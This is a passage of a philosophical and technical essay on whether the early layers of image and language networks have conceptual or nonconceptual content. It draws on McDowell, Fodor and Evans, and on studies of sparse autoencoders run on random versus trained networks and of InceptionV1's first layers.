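Nonconceptual content can be highly structured. On Peacocke's account of visual experience, we specify what a perceiver represents by saying, for each point around them that they can distinguish, whether a surface is there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The experience is correct if the surroundings fit this description. Peacocke later added a second kind of content, because a square turned by 45 degrees can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond while the description of every point stays the same. He proposed that the perceiver represents symmetry about lines through the middles of the sides when it looks like a square, and about lines through the corners when it looks like a diamond. The perceiver doesn't need the concept of symmetry for this. A first layer that registers brightness and orientation at every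 point of an image could therefore have highly structured content that isn't conceptual.

### More shades than words

The most discussed argument for nonconceptual content starts from our ability to see small differences. Most people can tell two very similar shades of red, say red₂₇ and red₂₉, apart when chips of each lie side by side. Only a colour expert has a separate concept for each shade, and everyone else would judge both chips to be red. Their experience of the chips differs in a way that the judgment "it's red" doesn't capture, so a correct description of the experience has to use concepts they lack. Evans asked rhetorically whether we really have as many colour concepts as shades we can discriminate.

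McDowell replied that this argument leaves out concepts expressed by pointing. A person who sees the chip can think of it as having *that shade*, and this concept is exactly as fine-grained as the experience it points to. When they then judge that the chip is red, they move from a more specific concept to a less specific one, so both steps are conceptual.

Critics have raised two main difficulties, the first of which concerns memory. A concept has to be usable in thought, which seems to require that the person can apply it again after the chip is gone. McDowell himself calls the ability to use "that shade" a recognitional capacity. But people discriminate shades far better than they remember them, and someone who saw red₂₇ a moment ago often can't say whether the chip now in front of them is the same shade. Sean Kelly therefore argues that perceivers don't have the concepts McDowell credits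 them with. Bill Brewer and Philippe Chuard respond by weakening or dropping the requirement that perceivers be able to recognise the shade again.

The other difficulty concerns the order of explanation. Heck and, later, Joseph Levine argue that a person has to see a shade before they can pick it out as "that shade", since otherwise they wouldn't know what they were pointing at. If seeing the shade explains how they have the concept, the concept can't give the experience its content. Brewer answers that having the experience just *is* entertaining a content that contains the demonstrative concept, so the experience doesn't come first and cause the concept.

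The memory objection seems to me stronger than the replies to it, at least against McDowell's own version. A capacity that lapses as soon as the sample disappears is hard to describe as recognitional. Brewer's answer to the second objection is consistent, but it restates the view that experience is conceptual and gives those who doubt it no reason to accept it. As Annalisa Coliva and José Luis Bermúdez point out, even if the appeal to "that shade" succeeded completely, it would show only that perceivers *have* concepts for everything they see. Conceptualism also requires that perceivers couldn't see these things without having the concepts.

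McDowell's reason for that claim comes from the dispute over the given. He thinks experience can justify a belief only if both have conceptual content, because only conceptual states can stand in rational relations. Heck replies that nonconceptual content can be consistent with a belief or make it more probable. Peacocke argues that part of what makes something the concept of a square is its link to a nonconceptual way of seeing squares, so a person who judges "that's square" from how it looks is judging rationally. Brewer objects that this doesn't explain how the person appreciates the look *as* a reason. Whether or not this objection holds for people, it matters less for an edge unit, which nobody expects to appreciate reasons.

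### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

"Nonconceptual" can describe a state or its content, a distinction due to Heck. A state is nonconceptual if a creature can be in it without having the concepts that a correct description of its content would use. A content is nonconceptual if it isn't composed of concepts. Suppose a child who lacks the concept of a hexagon correctly sees the shape of a hexagonal tile. Her state is nonconceptual, but someone could still hold that its content is conceptual, because she sees the same content that a geometer believes, that the tile is hexagonal, and only stands in a different relation to it.

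Most arguments in this area, including the one about shades, directly support only the claim about states. Bermúdez still thinks it is natural to extend the claim to content, because beliefs require concepts and perceptions don't, and it would be odd if that difference had nothing to do with the kind of content each has. But the claim about states doesn't force this extension. Robert Stalnaker takes the content of any belief or perception to be the set of possible worlds in which it would be true or accurate. On this view no content is made of concepts, not even the content of a belief about hexagons, and only the distinction between kinds of state remains.

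Tests on a network also provide evidence first about its states, and we need a further argument to say anything about what the content of those states is made of. If a feature responds to dogs in photographs but the network can't combine it with anything or draw conclusions from it, that is some evidence that the network is in a state that represents dogs without having the concept of a dog.

### Whose concepts?

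In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing finds "zero-crossings", the places where brightness changes most steeply, which tend to lie on edges. Very few people who can see have the concept of a zero-crossing. Philosophers call the states in this stage subpersonal because they are part of the visual system, not of what the person thinks or notices. The grammatical rules that linguists attribute to every speaker are another example.

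According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subpersonal states differ from beliefs in being cut off from the person's reasoning, so nobody uses a zero-crossing as a premise. Lack of awareness isn't what makes these states nonconceptual, since most people believe that the earth goes round the sun without having it in mind, and that belief still requires the concepts. (Whether what a person believes can influence such early stages is a separate empirical question.) McDowell and John Searle go further and hold that talk of content at this level is only "as if" talk, but most cognitive scientists do attribute content to such states. One approach ties a state's content to what evolution selected the stage to detect, so an edge detector that responds to the shadow on the white wall, a sharp contrast with no edge behind it, is in error. Beckmann and Queloz cite a parallel argument for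 language models, that training is also a process of selection and can give internal states functions that they may fail to fulfil.

Nonconceptual content is defined by the concepts that whoever is in the state lacks, which makes the definition hard to apply to subpersonal states. The person lacks the concept of a zero-crossing, but on Fodor's view a part of the mind can have its own vocabulary. Balog notes that, on that view, a visual module may use a concept that the person doesn't have. The same state could then be nonconceptual for the person and conceptual for the module.

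An image classifier contains no person who could count as the bearer of the concepts, so we have to choose a system. If we choose the whole network, an edge feature in the first layer looks subpersonal, because the network never outputs anything about edges and the feature affects its labels only through many further layers. If we choose the first few layers, the answer depends on whether they recombine edge representations and compute over them in the way Fodor's modules are supposed to. Two people can therefore agree on everything the network computes and still disagree about whether the feature is conceptual, because they have chosen different bearers. Anyone who claims that early features are conceptual should say which system is supposed to have the concepts.

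### Pictures and sentences

Fodor's "The Revenge of the Given" (2007) distinguishes conceptual from nonconceptual representations by their format. Fodor calls a representation iconic if it obeys what he calls the picture principle, according to which each part of a picture depicts part of what the whole picture depicts. Half of a photograph of a giraffe shows half of the scene, and no way of dividing the photograph is more correct than another. Sentences and thoughts are "discursive", which means that only some ways of dividing them are correct. "Judas is an apostle" divides properly into a name and a predicate, while an arbitrary stretch of it, such as "das is an", represents nothing.

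The phrase "three giraffes in the veldt" picks out a scene using the concepts *three*, *giraffe* and *veldt*, and a mind without those concepts can't use it. A photograph of the same scene also shows a family of giraffes, an odd number of animals, and some necks against the sky. It doesn't specify how to classify or count the things in it. A camera can take the photograph without having any concepts, and a viewer who has the concepts can learn from it that there are three giraffes.

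To find out whether minds contain icons, Fodor looks at processing time. Suppose a list gives the hair colour of every member of a department. Finding out whether anyone has red hair takes longer the more names the list contains, which psychologists call an item effect. With a group photograph, one could check through a filter that lets through only reddish light, which would take as long for 25 people as for five. So if a mental process shows no item effect, Fodor takes this as evidence, though not proof, that it works on icons. His main example is an experiment by Béla Julesz, who showed each eye an array of random dots. The two arrays were the same except that some dots in one were slightly displaced, and viewers saw the displaced region stand out in depth. The visual system must have compared the arrays to produce this effect. Adding dots doesn't make the effect harder to get, as it should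 if the visual system compared the arrays by listing each dot with its position.

Balog accepts that this is evidence of states in early vision that carry information without concepts. She doubts that it shows anything more:

- The states may be neither conceptual nor iconic. The absence of an item effect counts in favour of icons only if those are the two options.
- It is unclear what the picture principle means for a brain. Most bits of a brain event are too small or too scattered to represent a part of anything.
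- A representation must be able to *mis*represent, as Fodor agrees, and nobody has shown that these states can. His own theory of reference doesn't help, because it covers predicates, and icons have none.
- Fodor explains thinking as computation over sentence-like structures. If icons lack such structure, he still owes an account of how the mind gets from an icon to a belief.

Neural networks somewhat strengthen her first two points. A standard image classifier performs the same number of operations on every picture of a given size, whether it shows five people or 25. The number of items therefore doesn't affect its processing time in any layer, including the last, so the test can't distinguish formats in such a network. The visual system may likewise handle all the dots in parallel, whatever the format, which would also explain Julesz's result.

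The picture principle fits some early layers well and others badly. Any block of a pixel array depicts part of the scene, and the same is roughly true of any block of an edge detector's output map. But the embedding of the token "giraffe" is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the first half of the list doesn't represent the front half of a giraffe. The list doesn't divide into a name and a predicate either. It seems to be neither a picture nor a sentence, which is the sort of third possibility Balog has in mind. If so, we can't use Fodor's two formats to decide whether the first layer of a language model is conceptual.

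### What AI researchers mean by "concept"

Much of the literature on neural networks uses "concept" in a weaker sense than any of these philosophers do. The "distinct, reusable unit of information" that Barez and colleagues call a concept need not match anything humans have a word for, since a network may divide up its inputs in its own way. Under their definition, a concept must be distinct, which is a form of selectivity, and identifiable across contexts, which is a form of invariance. It need not be recombinable in Evans's sense or have a place in reasoning. The edge unit and the tomato sorter's colour reading both qualify easily. Early layers are full of concepts in this sense, but calling them conceptual for that reason doesn't conflict with anything that defenders of nonconceptual content believe.

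Beckmann and Queloz set a stricter standard for conceptual understanding in language models, which they distinguish from understanding facts and understanding the principles that unify facts. On their account, a model has conceptual understanding when it forms features that connect different manifestations of the same thing. Their main example is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude, which responds to pictures of the bridge and to many descriptions of it in several languages, but only weakly to similar bridges. This is good evidence that the feature is selective and much more invariant than any colour sorter.

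The evidence for the other two criteria is weaker. The paper describes how a model can represent a mountain as tall, symmetric and pyramid-shaped by adding the directions for those features. Adding directions combines the features, but doesn't by itself satisfy the Generality Constraint. The sum of *red*, *square*, *blue* and *circle* is the same for a red square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a red circle, and Evans's thinker has to be able to tell these apart. A model may well do so in another way, such as by keeping the square and the circle at different positions in the text, but someone would have to test that.

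As for inference, Beckmann and Queloz argue that MLP blocks supply conceptual connections, so that an active "cat" feature leads the model to activate "mammal" and "furriness". This resembles moving from a premise to a conclusion. They also point to the steering experiment, in which Claude described itself as having the bridge's towers and orange colour, so the feature evidently brings associated properties with it. But the researchers had fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and a feature can bring associations with it without being a reason for them. The experiment also provides little evidence about the first layers, since the researchers took the feature from the middle of the model.

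Others have tried to test the more demanding notions directly. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) propose tests of whether a system's behaviour is consistent with several of Fodor's criteria. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Raez (2022) reviews methods for finding concepts in hidden layers and concludes that there is some evidence of non-trivial inferential relations, but that our ability to identify the concepts is severely limited.

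Boge takes a middle position, saying that networks have "functional concept proxies". A functional concept proxy plays all the causal roles that a concept would play in a certain set of tasks, but fails to do so in some task outside that set. Boge doubts that networks have actual concepts, partly because nothing suggests that they are conscious, and partly because people can keep enriching a concept by connecting it to further meaningful ones. A network trained towards a single fixed objective may never form those links, and an altered task can then reveal that, for instance, its proxy for "dog" has no proper connection to legs and fur.

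The criteria a proxy must meet depend on the tasks. If the tasks are only to label pictures, a proxy needs selectivity and as much invariance as the pictures require. If they include answering new questions about what is in the pictures, it would also need recombination and some inferential role. If the set of tasks is narrow enough, the standard is very low. For example, Boge says that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person, though only because people designed it that way.

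The definition is harder for early features to meet than this suggests, because it compares what they do with what a concept does for someone who has it. People use the concept of an edge to describe a table or to warn a child away from a cliff. An image classifier does neither, and people don't ordinarily apply the concept of an edge to recognise a dog. So a first-layer edge unit can be indispensable to the network without being a proxy for the concept of an edge.

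## Structure present before any learning

A trained network's first layer may respond to edges or word fragments for reasons that have little to do with training. Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, the file format or tokenizer adds structure to the input, and the network's architecture makes some patterns easier to pick up than others. To find out what training adds, we first need to know how much structure comes from the data, the encoding and the architecture.

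### Two pixels and an edge detector

Take the same two neighbouring pixels from many photographs, $x_1$ on the left and $x_2$ on the right. Subtract each pixel's average, rescale so that each has a variance of 1, and suppose that their correlation is 0.9. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which such data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it. Here the two directions are the sum and the difference of the pixels, divided by $\sqrt2$ to give them unit length:

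$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)=\frac{1+1+2(0.9)}{2}=1.9, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}\right)=\frac{1+1-2(0.9)}{2}=0.1$$

The sum measures local brightness and accounts for 95 per cent of the variance. The difference is close to zero where the picture is even and large where dark meets bright, so it is already a small edge detector, like the made-up edge unit. Any positive correlation below 1 gives the same two directions. With a correlation of zero, both variances would be 1 and no direction would stand out. The edge detector therefore arises because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike.

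The example doesn't scale up well. In a long row of pixels whose correlations depend only on distance, the principal directions are close to sine waves that stretch across the whole row, whereas an edge unit covers a small region. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* describes the same problem in models of the brain. Researchers trained networks to perform PCA on photographs and compared them with simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to lines and edges. The networks resembled the cells in some ways but did not reproduce the cells' localised receptive fields.

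PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in 1996 that photographs contain further regularities, and that a good code should exploit them. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* gives the form of their model, which describes an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

$$I(x,y)=\sum_b h_b\, w_b(x,y)$$

All images share the same patterns $w_b$, but each image has its own weights $h_b$. The learning procedure adjusts the patterns to rebuild the images well with sparse weights, meaning that most weights are near zero and a few are large. Sparsity favours local patterns. Rebuilding an edge in one corner of a patch out of sine waves takes many waves, because they have to cancel each other everywhere else, but a single edge-shaped pattern in that corner can reproduce most of the edge.

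The patterns that Olshausen and Field obtained from natural images were localised and oriented, and each covered a limited range of fine or coarse detail. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* notes that simple cells' receptive fields also have these properties. The procedure used no labels, and its only task was to rebuild the images.

A model trained to produce sparse codes can learn edge filters from photographs alone, without labels for what they depict. Because the model still has to learn these filters, this doesn't show that they exist before training. Sparse autoencoders have almost the same training objective, so the sparse structure they find in a network may already have been in the data, with the network merely passing it on.

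### How a tokenizer cuts text

Language models receive text that an algorithm has already cut up according to its statistics. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the algorithm starts from single characters. It repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces in a body of text and merges the pair into a new piece, until the vocabulary has reached a chosen size. Suppose the text contains only "walked" (four times), "talked" (three times), "walks" (twice) and "red" (three times). The first five merges are:

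| Merge | Frequency | "walked" | "walks" | "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | w·a·l·k·e·d | w·a·l·k·s | r·e·d |
| e + d | 10 | w·a·l·k·ed | w·a·l·k·s | r·ed |
| a + l | 9 | w·al·k·ed | w·al·k·s | r·ed |
| al + k | 9 | w·alk·ed | w·alk·s | r·ed |
| alk + ed | 7 | w·alked | w·alk·s | r·ed |
| w + alked | 4 | walked | w·alk·s | r·ed |

(At the second merge, "l + k" is equally frequent. Choosing it would lead to "alk" as well.)

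The tokenizer's first merge produces "ed", which matches the past-tense ending but also appears in "red", where it isn't an ending. The fourth merge produces "alked", which joins part of the stem to the ending. After the fifth, "walked" is a single token and "walks" is three different ones, so the two forms of the verb no longer share any tokens. Frequency alone determined these merges. The input to a language model therefore has structure that partly follows the structure of words and partly hides it, and the early layers have to put some words back together.

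Token IDs also lack the order that pixel values have. Token 5,000 has no more in common with token 5,001 than with any other. Renumbering the vocabulary before training, and rearranging the rows of the embedding table to match, would not change what the model computes.

### Shuffling the pixels

A similar thought experiment isolates what the architecture contributes to an image network. Choose one random rearrangement of the pixel positions and apply it to every photograph in the training set and the test set. To a person, every picture now looks like noise. For a network whose first layer is fully connected (every unit has a weight for every pixel), nothing important has changed. If $P$ is the matrix that shuffles the pixels, then

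$$Wx = (WP^{\mathsf T})(Px)$$

because $P^{\mathsf T}P$ is the identity. A layer with the columns of its weight matrix rearranged in the same way gives the same activations for the shuffled picture as the original layer gives for the original. Training reaches such a layer just as easily, since random starting weights have no preferred order and each training step changes the rearranged weights by the same amounts.

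A convolutional network depends on which pixels are next to each other. After a photograph's pixels are shuffled, a three-by-three patch contains nine pixels from all over the photograph, and a difference between its left and right columns no longer marks an edge. Deeper layers, whose receptive fields cover the whole picture, may still recover something, but shuffling removes the local patterns that the first layer's small filters could have used.

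Two pixels that used to be neighbours still have a correlation of 0.9 after the shuffle, so the regularity remains in the data. A fully connected unit can use that correlation wherever the two pixels ended up, while a small convolutional filter can't if they are far apart. The image file arranges pixels in rows and columns, but a fully connected layer doesn't use that arrangement and has to learn from correlations which pixels belong together. Convolution builds in an engineer's assumption, made before training, that nearby pixels belong together and that the same patterns matter everywhere in the picture.

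### Networks with random weights

If the data, the encoding and the architecture already supply this much structure, an untrained network should contain features that look meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence of this. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which scientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "significant" brain activity from a standard analysis. In 2018, researchers found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly affect a network's output, can still look plausible when the network's weights are randomised. Other work around the same time found that probes could predict linguistic properties from randomised embeddings with high accuracy.

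*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a small demonstration with a BERT model whose weights were random. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. A random network still consistently turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different vectors, so the probe can learn from the labels which vectors are negative and which are positive.

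*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) describes two earlier comparisons using SAEs that had seemed more favourable to trained networks. In 2023, a team found that automatic interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language differs from chess because words for particular concepts, such as "serendipitous", occur rarely, so a sparse code for text will tend to correspond to meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

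They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers (every layer in the smallest models, every fourth in the largest) of five variants:

- the trained model;
- the model at "step 0", with the random weights it had before training;
- a model with all weights, including the embeddings, replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights of each matrix;
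- the same, except that the trained embeddings and the output matrix stay in place;
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs.

They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated each feature and wrote a description of the feature. It was then shown passages with some tokens marked and had to judge, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

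In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to guessing. The randomised versions of the smallest model had relatively low scores, but the gap was narrower in larger models. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of trained and randomised networks broadly equally well. Training the SAEs on more data or changing their dictionary size didn't change the pattern. The description score was generally not very sensitive. On the one-billion-parameter model, very small SAEs with only four active features per token rebuilt the activations much less well than the standard ones but got similar description scores.

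### What the random features respond to

A layer-4 feature in the step-0 model was described as being about written documents, such as academic papers and court documents, but the passages that activated it most included one about "abrasive papers", a kind of sandpaper. Another step-0 feature, in layer 12, was active for trainers at a tennis club, "task trainers" (simulators for practising a skill), and Asics trainers, which are shoes. These passages show that the features are highly selective for the tokens "papers" and "trainers" but don't track the meanings given in their descriptions.

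Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. If $p(t)$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its most activating passages, then

$$H=-\sum_t p(t)\ln p(t)$$

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8\approx 2.08$. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the randomised models, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. The control had high entropy throughout, so entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, since features that respond to noise also score highly.

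Entropy and description scores together separate the trained networks from the randomised ones better. In the randomised networks, features active on more kinds of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained networks also had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted a single description. We would expect this if training produces features that group different words by something they have in common, which is a form of invariance.

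Entropy in the trained models rises from the first layers onwards, so the features in those layers are the ones most like the single-token features of a random network. For example, one feature from layer 0 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model was most active on the token "Security" in passages about cyber security.

The variant that keeps the trained embeddings isn't free of learning. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked only at whether each number in a token's embedding was positive or negative. In the embedding tables of four trained language models, these signs were enough to detect nearly all of 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions. A network with random weights after such a table can pass on similarities between words that were learned in training. The step-0 network has no learned similarities to pass on, because its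 embeddings are random too.

### Preserved or created?

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for why SAEs find sparse features in random networks. The first is that the input already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input $x$ is a mixture $Dz$ of sparse features $z$ plus a little noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying it by any weight matrix gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

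which is again a mixture of the same sparse features, in different directions. The matrix has moved the features but has not made them any less sparse. The argument covers only linear steps, so they also passed a mixture of three sparse features through a small random MLP, and the output still showed the three features as separate arms in a plot.

The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser, or even introduce sparse structure that wasn't there. The same plot hinted at this, with fewer points between the arms after the MLP than before. A larger experiment used data generated from 512 features represented in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. An SAE could reconstruct these data with a much sparser code than it needed for Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. After both passed through a random MLP, this difference was much smaller,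 and the MLP's output was fairly sparse in both cases. Real word vectors from GloVe, an older set of embeddings, also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after a random MLP.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. The noise control favours preservation, at least for the description scores. Its features are close to indescribable even though it uses a trained network's weights, and its tokens have no consistent vectors. The step-0 network gives each token the same vector every time, and its features are easy to describe despite its random weights. Whether a person can label a feature therefore seems to depend more on consistent input than on learned weights. Sparsity created by a random layer could help an SAE, but it would not by itself give the resulting features anything in common that a person could name.

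### Randomising the autoencoder

A second sanity check leaves the language model unchanged and randomises the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started with artificial data built from known features. They made 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more frequent than others. Four kinds of SAE all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were mostly the frequent ones.

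On real activations, mainly from layer 12 of the 26 layers in Google's Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. One had a decoder whose directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions could move a little, as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more ("soft-frozen"). The third had a fixed random encoder, so that training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The results for one common SAE design were:

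| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a property such as the sentiment of a review, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing measures whether swapping features can, for instance, change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automatic descriptions, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

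Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, and that good results on the usual scores don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The conclusion about the scores is well supported, but "match" is too strong. The headline figures use the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline is best on all of them. In the paper's own tests, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

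The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned in training, which is large for a space of 2,304 dimensions. But raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowered probing accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.64, so this freedom doesn't fully explain the accuracy. The frozen decoder in the table has directions sampled from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so it starts with some of the data's structure. A feature's description also depends on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. When the encoder itself was random, only about 30 per cent of the features had description scores above 0.7.

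Korznikov and colleagues also looked at early layers of an image model, though less formally. They compared pictures that activated trained and random SAEs at layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP, a network that relates images to text. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Tests that random networks fail

In early reactions to Heap and colleagues, several interpretability researchers considered the findings valid but partly a product of the pipeline that writes and scores descriptions, according to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. If so, a better scoring method should distinguish trained networks from random ones.

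Checking whether features reappear when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is retrained may help distinguish what a network has learned from structure present before training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. About 52 per cent of the features had a close match in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent had one in at most 5 per cent. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

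One possible reason is that each SAE had 16,384 features, too few to give each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens its own. If a random network offers little except separate tokens, chance may determine which tokens get a feature. In a trained network, groups of related tokens could provide more definite targets. Gerasimov and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that unstable features in the trained model were more often described in terms of surface form. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features, against 11.3 per cent for stable features.

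In GPT-2, stable features also became more common with depth, so the early layers again look more like the random network than the later ones do. But unstable features aren't necessarily noise, because those from different runs occupied much the same subspaces.

For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that its own matching scores dropped sharply for untrained SAEs and for random activations. Another score, CKNNA, was higher for an untrained SAE than for the trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin recommends against two scores in the most widely used test suite and finds that the others vary more between repeated runs on the same SAE than people had assumed. Small differences between trained and random baselines are therefore hard to interpret in either direction.

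### What an interpretable early feature is evidence for

Suppose an SAE finds a feature in the first layer of a trained language model, and its automatic description, "written documents", gets a high score. This is good evidence that the layer's activations distinguish some tokens, such as "papers", from most others. It isn't evidence that training produced the distinction, because the step-0 Pythia model had a similar feature. It also doesn't show that the feature is about documents, since it may also be active for sandpaper.

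Randomising different parts of the network helps to locate the source of such a feature. If the feature remains with trained embeddings and random layers but disappears when the embeddings are random too, it probably comes from the embedding table. If it remains in both cases, giving each token a consistent vector is probably enough to produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such comparisons, including ones that randomise a single block or use a partly trained network.

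A feature that random networks share may still be important. The later layers of a trained model may rely on the difference between "papers" and "paper", whether or not the first layer had to learn it. Only an intervention such as ablation would show whether they do.

These results weaken an argument on each side of the dispute about the given. Early layers may still be raw material, but the material isn't formless, since photographs favour edge detectors and tokenizers split text into statistically chosen pieces. Sensible labels don't show that early features are conceptual, because features of random networks have them as well. A better argument for the conceptual view would need early features that disappear when the weights are randomised and that respond to different words or patterns with something in common.

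## The first layers of image networks

Convolutional image classifiers are a good place to look for early features that group different patterns by a shared property. Their first few layers are so close to the pixels that researchers can trace a unit's computation back to the input.

### Adding opposite edge filters

The smallest edge filter has two weights, −1 and +1. On a dark pixel followed by a bright one, (0, 10), it gives 10. On (10, 0) it gives −10, which ReLU turns into 0, so this filter detects an edge only if the left side is dark. A second filter with the weights +1 and −1 detects only edges whose right side is dark. A unit in the next layer can add the two activations:

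| Pixels | Filter (−1, +1) | Filter (+1, −1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum doesn't depend on which side is dark, so a layer that receives only the sum can't recover that information. But the sum is still 0 when there is no edge. Without ReLU, 10 and −10 would cancel, and the sum would be 0 for every pair of pixels.

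Adding the outputs of opposite filters after ReLU can also make a unit less sensitive to an edge's exact position. The weights (−1, +2, −1) give 10 on the pixels (0, 10, 10). If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the pixels become (0, 0, 10) and the filter gives −10, which ReLU turns into 0. The opposite weights (+1, −2, +1) give 0 after ReLU in the first position and 10 in the second, so the sum is 10 in both.

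Trained first layers contain larger versions of these filters. Many resemble Gabor filters, which consist of stripes of positive and negative weights that fade with distance from the centre. For vertical stripes, the weight at horizontal distance $x$ and vertical distance $y$ from the centre is

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

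where $\lambda$ is the combined width of one positive and one negative stripe, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fade, and $\varphi$ shifts the stripes sideways. With $\varphi=0$ there is a positive stripe in the middle, as in (−1, +2, −1). With $\varphi=-90°$ the weights are negative just left of the centre and positive just right of it, as in (−1, +1). Adding 180° to $\varphi$ reverses every sign, and rotating the coordinates gives the other orientations.

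Sparse-coding models learn similar filters from image statistics alone. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that early transformer layers become sensitive to oriented edges even when the models are trained in simulated "prenatal worlds".

### Five layers of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a 2014 convolutional network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In 2020 the Circuits project, an early attempt to reverse-engineer the network, published a catalogue of the 1,056 units in its first five layers. For each unit, the researchers looked at photographs that activated it, synthetic images optimised to activate it, and the weights that connect it to the layers before and after.

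The first layer of InceptionV1, conv2d0, consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters, which respond to transitions such as blue next to yellow. The researchers found the same two kinds in the first layer of every vision model they examined. InceptionV1's filters are messier than most, perhaps because little of the training signal reached the first layer. Its Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights.

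In the second layer, conv2d1, some units combine these pairs. The researchers called them complex Gabors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex. A complex Gabor receives positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including ones with light and dark reversed, so it responds to an edge of that orientation whichever side is dark. It also tolerates small changes in position, much as in the two- and three-pixel examples.

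About a quarter of the units in the third layer, conv2d2, detect lines longer than a single Gabor filter can cover. Others respond to corners, textures and tiny curves, which the network assembles from short straight segments at gradually changing angles. These units still respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern.

The fourth layer, mixed3a, has more complicated shape detectors, such as those for triangles and small circles. It also has units that respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all of their large weights are negative and come from colour units, so they roughly compute "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or …)". The triangle detectors are another case where a label can mislead, because later layers often seem to use them simply to detect several edges at once.

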